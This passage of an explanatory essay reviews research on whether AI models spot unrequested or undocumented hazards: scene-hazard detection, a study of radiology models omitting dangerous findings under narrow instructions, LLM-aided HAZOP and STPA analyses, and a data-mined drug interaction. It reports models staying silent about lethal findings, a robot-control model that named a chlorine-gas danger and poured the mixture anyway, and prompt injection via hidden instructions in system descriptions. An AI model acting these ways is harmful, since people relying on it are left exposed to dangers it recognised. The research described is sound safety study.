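| Mistral Large | 0.62 / 0.94 | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.66 / 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 / 0.95 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.68 / 0.98 |
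| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 / 0.89 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.71 / 0.97 |

With step-by-step prompts, the models missed very few hazards but flagged many scenes that had none. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to give a valid answer to these prompts, so its figures for them are less reliable. When the prompts included examples, the models flagged fewer scenes and missed more hazards. The models were worse at recognising anomalies, where even the best combination of model and prompt had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.83. The researchers also found it harder to agree on what counted as an anomaly.

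The precision of 0.71 depends on how common hazards are. Indukuri and colleagues used equal numbers of images from the four classes, so half the test images were hazardous. GPT-4.1's step-by-step results imply that it flagged about 40% of the harmless scenes, compared with about 22% when it had examples. Suppose a site camera takes 10,000 pictures and 100 of them show a hazard. At the same rates, the results would be as follows.

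| GPT-4.1 | Real hazards flagged | Harmless scenes flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 97 of 100 | about 3,900 | 2.4% |
| Four examples | 90 of 100 | about 2,200 | 3.9% |

Somebody would have to check thousands of pictures to find about a hundred hazards, and might well stop checking carefully. The false alarm rate could be lower in practice, since half the harmless test images were deliberately odd and an ordinary site has fewer odd scenes. The precision figures do not show how many of the false alarms came from those odd images. But Indukuri and colleagues describe cases where a model misread the context, including one where it mistook ketchup on a person for blood. They consider false alarms preferable to missed hazards, but that is harder to defend when there are thousands of pictures to check.

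The researchers also tested their prompts on an earlier set of 200 photographs that another team had labelled as dangerous or safe. The prompt without examples was significantly more accurate than that team's own prompt, which had asked only whether a scene was dangerous or safe. This suggests that a separate label for "odd" helps a model distinguish oddness from danger. The prompt with worked examples did poorly on these photographs, although it had given the best hazard results on the main set, so an operator cannot assume that a prompt tuned on one collection of scenes will suit another.

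Indukuri and colleagues created their main images by writing descriptions of pictures from public datasets and generating new images from those descriptions. The subjects included construction sites, natural disasters and chemical spills. A generated hazard is likely to be typical of its kind and easy to see, while a hazard in a real photo may be half hidden or out of focus. High recall on the generated images is therefore weak evidence that a model would notice a hairline crack in a dim corner.

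A few non-expert annotators decided which scenes were dangerous, and they excluded images they could not agree on. As with any list of known hazards, a correct flag for a danger they missed counts as a false alarm. Engineers who tune a model to ignore things that are merely odd may therefore also suppress flags for hazards that so far seem merely odd to everyone, as the low ozone readings over Antarctica once did.

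### What a narrow instruction leaves out

Every model in that study was told to look for hazards. In ordinary use, a model often has a more specific job, such as measuring a lump on a scan or tracking the car in front. People doing such jobs can miss something obvious. In one experiment, 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules (small lumps that may be cancerous) did not report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, looked for the same effect in AI systems.

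Shin wrote 64 short radiology scenarios by combining eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight dangerous findings elsewhere in the chest or abdomen, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped around a lung can quickly kill the patient. The scenarios were text and stated the dangerous finding, so the models did not need to interpret an image. Each model received every scenario three times, with a different instruction each time. The focused instruction asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the exclusive instruction told the model to report only the nodule, and the open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings.

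| Model | Focused | Exclusive | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.09 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.48 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |

The figures are the share of scenarios in which the model reported the dangerous finding. Shin calls the difference between the open and the narrower instruction the "inattentional gap". For each scenario, it is

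gap = R(open) − R(task),

where R is 1 if the model reports the finding and 0 if it does not. Shin counts only scenarios where R(open) is 1. This separates findings that the model leaves out because of the task from findings that it cannot report at all.

The models mostly did the job they were given. In a later run of the focused scenarios, GPT-4o completed 88% of the nodule work-ups but omitted the dangerous finding in 80% of the scenarios. GPT-4o would have scored well on a test of the nodule work-up alone.

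Shin found a weaker effect in 36 driving scenarios. When told to report the status of the car ahead, the four models mentioned the other hazard in 58% to 97% of cases. The driving hazards were dramatic events such as a child entering the road, and Shin suggests that models are more likely to leave out less striking dangers. If so, they would be more likely to leave out undocumented hazards, which often begin as something unremarkable. But the two sets also differ in subject and wording, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

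In another test, Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule. With no specific question, the models reported the dangerous finding every time. With one question, they almost never did, and their average answer shrank from 1,770 characters to 189. As Shin added more questions and the answers grew longer, the two Claude models began to mention the finding again, and with three questions Haiku did so 88% of the time. The two OpenAI models never mentioned it, even in their longer answers. Length alone therefore does not explain the omissions, although a short answer leaves little room for anything extra.

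For the image experiment, Shin placed either a yellow star or a faint disc on twelve chest images, in different positions, to make 48 test pictures. Shin asked the models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything in the image, including anything unexpected or artificial. GPT-4o mentioned the star in 96% of its descriptions but never when counting ribs. Sonnet mentioned it in 88% of its descriptions and 54% of the time when counting ribs.

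This experiment is less convincing than the text scenarios. The open instruction all but states that there may be an artificial object, and GPT-4o also reported one in 36% of the images that had none. A yellow star is also not a medical hazard. Shin later found that two of the twelve images were duplicates and two were not X-rays, although excluding them changed the results little.

### Did the models simply follow instructions?

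One objection is that the models did what the user asked. Someone who requests a report on a nodule and gets one has no grounds for complaint, and calling the omission "blindness" may make following instructions sound like a defect.

Shin replies that instructions also cause the effect in humans. People in the original gorilla experiment missed the gorilla because they were counting basketball passes. In another study Shin cites, eleven of twelve eye doctors overlooked signs of iron poisoning when they were asked whether the patient had a melanoma. The analogy is limited because Shin's experiments record only what the models wrote. The people may never have noticed the gorilla or the signs of iron poisoning, but a model might have fully processed the pneumothorax and still left it out.

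The objection is strong for the exclusive instruction. If a user forbids a model to mention anything else, the model complies by staying silent, so we learn little about what it can recognise. The objection is weaker for the focused instruction, where the user asked for a detailed work-up but did not rule out other remarks. A radiologist who wrote up a nodule and left out a tension pneumothorax could not defend the report by citing the wording of the request.

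Narrow instructions did not stop every model from reporting dangers. Shin ran 24 of the scenarios on three flagship models. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the dangerous finding in 83% to 96% of cases under the narrower instructions, in one case introducing it as something it "can't ethically ignore". It still reported the finding in 96% of cases when Shin forbade any other finding or safety caveat and told it that mentioning one would count as failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the finding in at most 9% of cases under the narrower instructions, and GPT-5 never did.

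Shin suggests that developers may weight obedience and safety reporting differently in training, which outsiders cannot check. Size does not explain the pattern, since GPT-4o did no better than the smaller version. GPT-5's ability to reason before answering did not solve the problem either, though the evidence for this is thin. GPT-5 often used its entire output limit on reasoning and returned no answer, which left only nine usable comparisons for the focused instruction. A model that reports a quarter of such findings on average would still have about a 7% chance of reporting none in nine.

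An omission is equally risky for an operator whatever its cause. When a model given a narrow task reports no other dangers, that is poor evidence that there are none. But the cause affects the remedy. If the models can report the finding and leave it out because of the instruction, changing the instruction may fix the problem without a better model. The robot-control case described earlier, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote that a mixture would release chlorine gas and then poured it, also suggests that knowing about a danger and raising it are separate abilities.

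### How firm the result is

Shin worked alone and built the 64 scenarios from templates. The scenarios reuse the same eight nodules and eight findings, so they provide less independent evidence than 64 real cases would. When Shin allowed for this, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's focused rate widened from 2–14% to 0–23%. The wider interval is still far below GPT-4o's rate under the open instruction.

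Two language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each answer mentioned the finding. They agreed closely, and Shin checked some of their decisions by hand. Both judges were also among the models tested. When Shin rescored Haiku's answers without Haiku as a judge, no rate changed by more than five percentage points.

A more serious problem is that the judges in the main experiments read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so they could have missed a warning near the end. Three weeks later, Shin repeated the focused test with the full answers, and the two OpenAI models reported the finding in 19% to 20% of cases, about twice the original rate. Some of that increase may reflect changes to the models rather than the longer text. The models still left out most of the findings, but the exact rates in the first table are less reliable than the large gap between the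 rates under different instructions.

The models in the main experiment were not the strongest available when Shin ran it in June 2026, and companies have since released successors to the flagships too. No independent team appears to have published a replication on newer models. In a related 2025 study that Shin cites, multimodal models tended to carry out flawed requests, such as ones that mentioned absent objects, without pointing out the flaw, though they could often identify it when asked directly. This fits Shin's result, but the flaws were in the requests, not in the safety of the scene. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 behaved so differently that an operator would need to test the particular model in use.

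Evidence from real images is also limited. In a small pilot with unaltered chest X-rays, one model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open-ended question but did not mention it when asked to count ribs. Shin could not reliably measure the effect because the judges often disagreed about what the X-rays showed and some models refused to read them.

### A second reader with an open question

Shin's remedy keeps the narrow task and adds a second model. In 24 of the radiology scenarios, GPT-4o mini wrote its usual nodule report and never mentioned the dangerous finding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report with the original description and instructions to flag any critical finding the report had left out, and it caught all 24 omissions.

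The second reader was a different and more capable model, but it probably succeeded mostly because of the open question, since GPT-4o mini also reported nearly all of these findings when given the open instruction. Asking that question separately takes one more request to a model, but it lets the hospital keep its short nodule report and still get a broader check.

A perfect score on 24 cases does not rule out failures. A reader that catches 88% of omissions would still get all 24 about one time in twenty, and these cases again came from a handful of templates. The second reader was also given the finding in text. With images, it would first have to detect the problem, and the four models in the image experiment missed between 4% and 33% of the inserted objects under the open instruction.

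Shin also ran the second reader on 24 scenarios with no dangerous finding apart from the nodule, to rule out that it had caught all 24 omissions by objecting to every report. It raised a false alert in three of these scenarios, but did not invent an acute condition in any of them. In one, it objected to the report's classification of the nodule and recommended follow-up, and in the other two, it objected that the report had left out reassuring details. If one report in a hundred omitted something critical, then 10,000 reports at these rates would produce 100 useful alerts and about 1,240 false ones. Hospitals may find that acceptable if an alert takes a few seconds to dismiss, but the false alert rate is very uncertain because it is based on only three alerts.

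Shin proposes that regulators or buyers test for the gap before accepting a system. The evaluator would run the same cases twice, once with the narrow task and once with an open question. To pass, the system would have to report unrequested hazards under the narrow task at a rate that is at least a fixed fraction of its rate under the open question. The test is practical because it needs no access to the model's training. However, a system that recognises few hazards under the open question could pass easily.

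The same limit applies to undocumented hazards. All of Shin's dangerous findings are in medical textbooks, and the gap covers only findings that the model reports when asked openly. For any hazard, the chance that a model mentions it during a narrow task is

P(reported during the task) = P(reported when asked openly) × P(still reported during the task, given that it would be reported openly).

The first factor on the right was close to 1 for the textbook findings, and Shin measured the second. For undocumented hazards, the first factor is unknown and could be much lower. Suppose a model would recognise 30% of these hazards when asked openly, and would report 8% of the ones it can recognise during a narrow task, the rate for GPT-4o in the first experiment. It would then report 2.4% of all undocumented hazards. Adding a second model with the same ability and asking it an open-ended question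 could raise that to 30%, but both models would miss the other 70%.

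## Do language models find hazards that expert safety studies missed?

Shin tested models on dangers from medical textbooks, so the results reveal little about hazards that experts have never written down. In hazard analysis, researchers can test this more directly by giving a language model a design that engineers have already analysed and comparing the two lists of hazards. If a real hazard appears only on the model's list, the model has found a hazard that was undocumented, at least for that design.

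Since 2023, researchers have compared hazards identified by language models with those listed in expert safety studies. The models produce plausible hazards that are missing from the experts' lists, along with many errors. However, none of the studies appears to report how many of the extra items were both real and new to the experts.

### Two ways to search a water heater

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) used a system simple enough to analyse by hand. Cold water flows into a tank, a heater warms it, and hot water flows out. A thermometer sends the temperature to a controller, which turns the heater on with an "enable" signal.

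In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which is common in the process industries, a team works through a drawing of the plant one pipe at a time. For each pipe, the team combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with "flow" to name possible deviations, then asks what could cause each one, what harm would follow and what already protects against it. The first rows for the cold-water pipe might look like this:

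| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No water flows in | Someone has closed the supply valve | The tank drains and the heater overheats |
| More | Water flows in faster than it flows out | A valve sticks open | The tank overflows |
| Reverse | Water flows back into the supply pipe | The supply pressure drops | Hot water comes out of a cold tap and scalds someone |

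The team then does the same for temperature, pressure and other quantities.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), starts from control instead of flow. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes its four steps. First, analysts name the losses to prevent, such as a burn, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as water leaving the tank above 90°C. Second, they draw a diagram of the controllers, the commands each one sends and the feedback it receives. Third, they ask how each command could be unsafe. Fourth, they look for reasons why that might happen. For the enable signal, the third step might produce the following "unsafe control actions".

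| Problem with the signal | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | It never comes, and the water stays lukewarm | Bacteria such as Legionella grow in the tank |
| Wrong | It comes while someone is repairing the heater | The person gets an electric shock |
| Mistimed | It comes before the tank has filled | The heater overheats |
| Wrong length | It continues after the water is hot enough | The water scalds someone |

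In the fourth step, the analysts might consider a thermometer in the outlet pipe. If nobody draws water for an hour, the water in the pipe cools, and the controller keeps the heater on while the tank gets dangerously hot, even though no part has failed. HAZOP teams could also find this problem by asking about "more temperature", but STPA directs analysts to the controller from the start. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), which promotes a control-based approach, argues that HAZOP and other older tools rest on incomplete assumptions about what causes accidents.

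Both methods make analysts ask questions they might otherwise skip, but the analysts still have to know the answers. The guide word "less" prompts a team to consider lukewarm water, but the team will record a hazard only if somebody knows about the bacteria. A language model could help because its training text covers more subjects than any one team.

A model could also save labour. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions, four for each command, and 320 scenarios that explain them. They leave the first two steps to engineers and give the resulting diagram to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which proposes unsafe control actions and scenarios. An engineer then rejects the wrong ones and adds any that are missing.

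*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of dividing the work between analysts and ChatGPT. In the simplest, the analysts named the system and the method, and ChatGPT did the whole analysis. In the next, they prompted it step by step without questioning its answers. In the most demanding, they analysed each answer and used what they learned to write the next question.

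### How often the models are right

Diemert and Weber asked ChatGPT 78 yes-or-no questions about three versions of the water heater. A typical question was whether sending the enable signal too early could bring the outgoing water above 90°C. They then labelled every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

They found some useful text in 64% of the answers and something incorrect in 59%, so many answers had both. Only 35% of all the words were correct and useful. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that the cold-water valve does not affect the temperature of the outgoing water, although letting in cold water cools the tank.

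The answers got worse as the system became more complex. The share of incorrect words was 11% for the simplest heater, 17% for the next and 36% for the most complex, which was still far simpler than a chemical plant. Qi and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity in two other systems, although their simplest diagrams supplied only five commands. They also counted the unsafe control actions that were correct, rather than the words that were incorrect, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

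The water heater experiment was not designed to find unlisted hazards. Each question named a command and a dangerous event, so ChatGPT only had to judge whether one could lead to the other. Diemert and Weber also told it that there were no other dangerous events. In early trials without that statement, ChatGPT suggested others, such as the water freezing.

In the final description, the surroundings were above 0°C and the incoming water was at least 5°C, so a warning about freezing would be a false alarm. But someone installing the heater in an unheated shed would want that warning. Instructions that make a model's answers easier to score can therefore remove the answers that matter most here. Shin's instruction to report only the lung nodule had a similar effect.

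Other early tests found serious errors. Charalampidou and colleagues gave ChatGPT one command at a time and found only about half of its outputs correct, according to Raeisdanaei and colleagues. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of slides from an MIT website, describes an attempt to analyse a satellite with ChatGPT, which never produced a hazard that met the method's definition. It suggested, for example, that the onboard processor might fail to execute commands correctly. In STPA, that is a possible cause of a hazard, which is an unsafe condition of the whole satellite. The distinction matters because analysts who start from a list of component failures tend to miss accidents in which every component works.

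In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and another systems-based method on their own. Both models failed to consider the system as a whole or to follow up on their earlier answers. Each step of STPA builds on the one before, so failing to follow up undermines the method even if the individual answers are good. Fraunhofer IKS's *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification* similarly criticizes asking for a list of hazards in a single prompt, which often produces inconsistently structured output that engineers struggle to trace.

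Language models seem better at suggesting possibilities than at judging them. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 to assess six consumer products, including fire extinguishers, window blinds and bath toys, then surveyed product safety professionals about the quality of the results. ChatGPT did relatively well at suggesting ways a product could fail and ways to reduce the risk. But the professionals found its guidance too generic, occasionally outlandish and shallower than an expert's. Some other models had similar strengths and weaknesses.

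A model could do well at brainstorming in that test by recalling known hazards, without discovering new ones. Collier and colleagues chose the products from US recall records going back to 1973, so each had well-documented hazards. Window-blind cords, for example, have strangled hundreds of children since the 1970s.

### What a reference list cannot score

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini on one plant drawing. Each model had to produce a complete HAZOP worksheet from the same prompt, without human help. The researchers compared the results with a reference worksheet prepared by experts.

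All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, but even at 37%, only about 13 of those would be valid. The safeguards the models suggested were mostly procedures, such as telling staff to check something.

A worksheet can closely resemble an expert's and still be wrong, because HAZOP entries share so much vocabulary. For example, "The closed valve raises the upstream pressure" and "the closed valve lowers the upstream pressure" differ by one word but would lead an engineer to opposite conclusions.

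A reference list contains only the hazards that experts found, so even a perfect method of comparing meanings would not solve the problem. Suppose the experts list 40 hazards. Model A lists all 40 and nothing else. Model B lists 30 of them plus 30 other items, and investigators later find that six of those other items are real hazards.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Items on the experts' list | 40 | 30 |
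| Extra items | 0 | 30 |
| Sensitivity, scored against the list | 100% | 75% |
| Positive predictive value, scored against the list | 100% | 50% |
| Real hazards that the experts missed | 0 | 6 |

Model A gets perfect scores and contributes nothing new. Model B looks much worse, but the plant's owners might learn more from it.

In general, let M be the number of items that match the list, E the number of extra items, and r the share of extra items that are real hazards. Scoring against the list gives

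positive predictive value = M / (M + E),

but the true value is

(M + rE) / (M + E).

For Model B, this is (30 + 6) / 60, or 60%. The number of new hazards is rE, but the list contains no information about r, so someone has to investigate the extra items to find it. If r were zero, the score of 50% would be right and all 30 extra items would waste the engineers' time.

Agreement with the list is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Qi and colleagues took their expert analyses from published papers, which may have been in ChatGPT's training data. If so, ChatGPT could reproduce an expert's hazard without analyzing the design.

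Researchers also have to decide when two differently worded items describe the same hazard. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, faced this problem when they compared analyses by different models. Their original program compared identifiers and reported total disagreement when two models simply gave the same controller different names. They replaced it with a measure called Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words that two items share by the number of distinct words in both:

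J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The program ignores very common words and treats two items as the same if J is at least 0.4. "Valve stays open" and "valve stays closed" match because they share two of their four distinct words, which makes J 0.5. "Heater runs too long" and "controller never stops the enable signal" do not match, although they may describe the same problem.

Tetteh and colleagues also used a separate language model to compare items by meaning, which raised the match rate by 43 to 61 percentage points. Meaning-based matching can make mistakes too, and they treat its result as an upper limit. But with a gap that large, many supposedly new hazards could be known ones in different words.

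### Items that the experts had not listed

Qi and colleagues make the strongest claim for the models, writing that a carefully designed process "may outperform human experts". They analysed a car's automatic emergency braking system and a system that adjusts electricity demand, and compared the results with published expert analyses. When ChatGPT worked from a single prompt, it found some new unsafe control actions but missed some that the experts had listed. With step-by-step prompting, it found all those the experts had listed and more. The process identified the most when analysts studied each answer.

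The comparison favours the combined approach because the analysts who questioned ChatGPT at every step spent more time and used more of their own skill than in the other versions. They might have found additional items without ChatGPT if they had kept working. The step-by-step version is better evidence of the model's own ability, because the analysts did not question its answers. Even so, the published analyses were not hard to extend. The braking system analysis listed four unsafe control actions for the brake command, and its writers may have known of others that they left out.

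Two independent expert teams checked the results, making this one of the few studies where experts reviewed the extra items. But "correct" meant accurate and useful, so an item could be correct without being new. Qi and colleagues show the additions in diagrams but do not count how many were real hazards that the original experts had not considered.

They expect a model to help when analysts overlook a risk that standards or academic papers already describe, because a model with broad knowledge can remind them of it. They expect human analysts to have the advantage when a risk is too new or too specific to one system to appear in the general literature. A risk unknown to both stays hidden until somebody extends the knowledge of one or the other. Most of the hazards that models would be expected to find are therefore already recorded elsewhere, like the danger of an open-air explosion at Buncefield.

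A model might find an undocumented hazard by combining known facts about a particular design, as someone could have done with the ice in the Boeing 777's fuel system. HAZOP and STPA encourage this kind of reasoning because, in each row, the analyst considers what would follow from a specific change. To test whether a model can find such hazards, researchers would need to check that nobody had already recorded its conclusion, and these studies do not report doing so.

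Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, tested ChatGPT on motorised gates, autonomous transport vehicles, weaving machines and rotary printing presses. After rounds of feedback from experts, ChatGPT's analyses agreed completely with the established ones for all four. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from people who knew the answers, and ChatGPT's agreement could have a similar explanation if the experts' feedback supplied the missing answers. Iyenghar also reports that ChatGPT found "additional scenarios and edge cases", but does not say how many were real and previously unknown.

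*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) proposes using language models to help engineers anticipate hazards in software with machine learning components. According to Raeisdanaei and colleagues, Hong and his co-authors found hazards "worth addressing" but did not assess the quality of the results on a large scale. Other experts may already have known about these hazards, so the finding does not show that language models identify hazards that expert studies missed.

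In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) also asked system experts to assess the coverage, accuracy and usefulness of a model's work, in this case a HAZOP of a portable water production system. As with the other expert reviews, there appears to be no published count of extra items that proved both new and real.

The counts are missing partly because companies rarely publish their hazard studies. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, give this shortage as their reason for comparing models and asking for experts' opinions instead of validating the output against industrial studies. Investigating the output also takes far longer than generating it. Their system writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes, but engineers who spent three minutes on each row would need ten hours. If the rows were no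 more accurate than those in Lee and colleagues' test, between 126 and 162 of them would be invalid.

Narrower prompts can reduce errors, but they may also miss real hazards. Qi and colleagues tested three kinds of prompt on 38 commands in the electricity system. A specialised prompt that spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points over a plain question. But a general prompt, which consisted mainly of instructions to act as a safety expert and avoid repetition, produced 1.5 more correct items per command than the specialised one. An engineer looking for hazards the team missed might reasonably prefer the general prompt and accept more checking.

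A list of hazards can be useful even when parts of it are wrong. Diemert and Weber found that reading ChatGPT's explanations made them think more critically and sometimes led them to insights that were not in its answers. Their scores include neither this benefit nor the risk that analysts who start from a model's list search less widely themselves.

### Newer models and a tool that analyses itself

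Most of this evidence comes from models that companies have since replaced. Lee and colleagues' study, for example, appeared in February 2026 but used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but the studies do not measure whether newer models find more hazards that experts missed.

Tetteh and colleagues used one of Anthropic's 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.8, along with several older ones. Their tool carries out STPA and checks its own output. An ordinary program creates an empty slot for each combination of controller, command and type of problem, and the language model must either fill the slot or explain why it does not apply, so no combination is skipped by accident. For the water heater's enable signal, the program would create the four rows in the STPA table above. Other checks look for vague safety requirements, unverified standards and overconfident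 claims.

The researchers also applied STPA to the tool itself. They identified dangers such as an unlogged model call, or a system description with hidden instructions that steer the analysis. They used these dangers to derive eight rules for running such tools safely, then put those rules into the model's prompt along with 21 rules for writing the analysis.

Tetteh and colleagues measured coverage by searching the tool's analysis of itself for keywords related to each rule. In an early run, coverage of the eight rules rose to 100% when the prompt contained all of them. The gain disappeared when they repeated the experiment with settings that reduce random variation. Using GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the tool covered six of the eight rules when the prompt contained none of them and three when it contained all of them. Over three repeats, the averages were 4.7 and 3.0. The researchers conclude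 that most of the differences between prompts were noise.

The failed gain concerned the management of an AI tool, not plant hazards, so it does not show that models are bad at finding them. It does make a single impressive run less convincing. A longer text also has more chances to contain the keywords. When the researchers expanded the tool's description from 66 words to 490 without adding any components, coverage rose from four subjects to all eight.

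The better models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, together covered all eight subjects in the tool's self-analysis. They did so again for a code-review assistant whose description did not mention logging, fixed model versions or hidden instructions. The prompt already contained the eight rules, so the models only had to apply them to a new system, not deduce the dangers themselves. The older pair covered six of the eight without any rules, which is better evidence of independent recognition, although these are familiar problems in software and AI engineering.

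The 21 rules for writing the analysis had a clearer benefit. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented citations and overconfident conclusions, and adding the rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Engineers would probably waste less time on fabricated claims, but the test did not measure whether the tool found more real hazards.

Tetteh and colleagues used five pre-2026 language models to analyse an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. No human experts analysed the same systems or reviewed the results, so Claude's additional 138 per system could be real hazards, repetitions or mistakes. The researchers call expert assessment the most important validation still missing.

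Filling every slot does not guarantee a complete analysis either. The language model first draws the diagram of controllers and commands, and the program creates slots only for what is in that diagram. If the model left out the water heater's inflow valve, the worksheet would contain nothing about opening that valve too late, even if every slot were filled.

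## What happened when data mining flagged an unknown drug interaction?

The hazard-analysis studies left most of the models' extra suggestions uninvestigated, so nobody knows how many were real. Drug-safety researchers have investigated at least one computer-generated warning. In 2016 a team at Columbia University searched medical records by computer and flagged a possible danger in taking two common drugs together, the antibiotic ceftriaxone and the acid reducer lansoprazole. Other researchers have since looked for harm in tens of thousands of patients. Their results mostly support the warning, but the size of the danger is still in doubt.

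The Columbia method was statistical data mining that predates today's language models, and it is weak evidence about what they can do. But this is a rare case in which a computer flagged a hazard that apparently no one had recorded, and researchers then spent years trying to find out whether the hazard is real.

### From side-effect reports to a heart cell

After each heartbeat, the heart's cells have to reset electrically. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records this activity, and the QT interval is the time from the start of the electrical cycle to its end. Doctors usually correct it for heart rate and call the result QTc. If the interval gets too long, the heart can develop a potentially fatal rhythm called torsades de pointes. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Big Data Analysis is “Next Frontier” in Identifying Harmful Drug Interactions* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration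 (FDA) treats 500 milliseconds as the threshold of concern.

Nicholas Tatonetti, who led the Columbia team, said that developers withdraw experimental drugs that might prolong the QT interval, but that nobody checks combinations for the same effect. A thousand drugs form 499,500 pairs, far too many to test in a laboratory.

A journalist suggested looking for this harm. Columbia University Medical Center's *Dangerous Drug Interactions Uncovered with Data Science* (2016) describes how Sam Roe of the Chicago Tribune contacted Tatonetti, who had been searching for drug pairs that raise blood sugar. Roe introduced him to Raymond Woosley, an expert on the QT interval, who supplied a list of drugs known to prolong it.

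Lorberbaum, Sampson and colleagues (2016), in *Coupling Data Mining and Laboratory Experiments to Discover Drug Interactions*, mined 1.8 million reports of suspected side effects from the FDA's database. They looked for both direct and indirect signals, where a signal is a flag that justifies further investigation. A direct signal comes from reports that name the harm itself. But a doctor whose patient faints at home may never take an ECG, so the report will mention only the fainting.

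The indirect method can flag a pair of drugs even if no report on the pair mentions the QT interval. Suppose fainting appears in 2% of reports for most drugs but in 6% for drugs known to prolong the QT interval, and palpitations follow the same pattern. If both are as common in reports on the pair as in reports on the drugs known to prolong the interval, the algorithm flags the pair. The team found both kinds of signal for ceftriaxone and lansoprazole.

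The algorithm therefore found a new cause of a known harm by learning from its known causes. Woosley could not have supplied a list of causes for a kind of harm that nobody had recognised.

The side-effect reports produced hundreds of suspect drug pairs. To narrow them down, the researchers checked 1.6 million ECGs from about 380,000 patients at Columbia's hospital and found that several dozen of the pairs were also associated with longer QT intervals. They ended up with eight pairs that nobody had previously linked to the condition. They chose the most widely used of the four pairs with the largest effects for laboratory tests.

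The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that patients who took both ceftriaxone and lansoprazole within seven days had longer QT intervals than those who took only one of the drugs, by an average of 12 milliseconds in men and 9 in women. Among men, the QT interval reached 500 milliseconds in 19.3% of those on both drugs, 14.2% of those on ceftriaxone alone and 12.8% of those on lansoprazole alone. The high figures for the single drugs suggest that many of these patients were already seriously ill.

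In the laboratory, the team measured electric current through the hERG channel, which lets potassium out of heart cells and helps them reset. Most drugs that prolong the QT interval block this channel. Neither ceftriaxone nor lansoprazole affected the current alone in these tests, but together they reduced it at concentrations that occur in patients.

Each stage removes some false alarms, but only if it does not repeat the previous stage's mistakes. A first test that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pairs would produce about 5,000 false flags from half a million pairs. A second test that wrongly passes 5% of harmless pairs would cut these to about 250 if the two tests' errors are independent. Side-effect reports and ECGs are not fully independent. If doctors tend to give two drugs to people with heart trouble, both sources may link the pair to heart trouble. The cell experiment avoids this problem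 because the researchers decide which cells get which drug, but it cannot measure how often patients are harmed.

Lorberbaum and colleagues also ran a negative control, a comparison in which they expected to find no effect. They replaced ceftriaxone with cefuroxime, a related antibiotic that had no signal with lansoprazole in the side-effect reports. People who need both an antibiotic and a stomach drug are often ill, and illness might lengthen the QT interval. If illness alone explained the effect, patients on cefuroxime and lansoprazole should have shown a similar one. The researchers found no significant effect from this pair in patients or cells.

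The control makes a general effect of infection, or of this family of antibiotics, less likely. It is weaker evidence if doctors reserve ceftriaxone for sicker patients, but that would not explain the difference in the cells. The control is also a small test of the algorithm, which was right about one pair it flagged and one it did not, though random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time.

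### Caution, then a study of patients

The team informed the FDA and the drugs' developers. Other experts found the result interesting but did not think doctors should act on it. In an editorial published with the study, Dan Roden of Vanderbilt University and his co-authors wrote that the findings were not robust enough to justify advising doctors to avoid the combination in all patients. Roden recommended a small clinical trial. Sean Hennessy, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the study raised a hypothesis that others should confirm or refute, but was not "clinically actionable".

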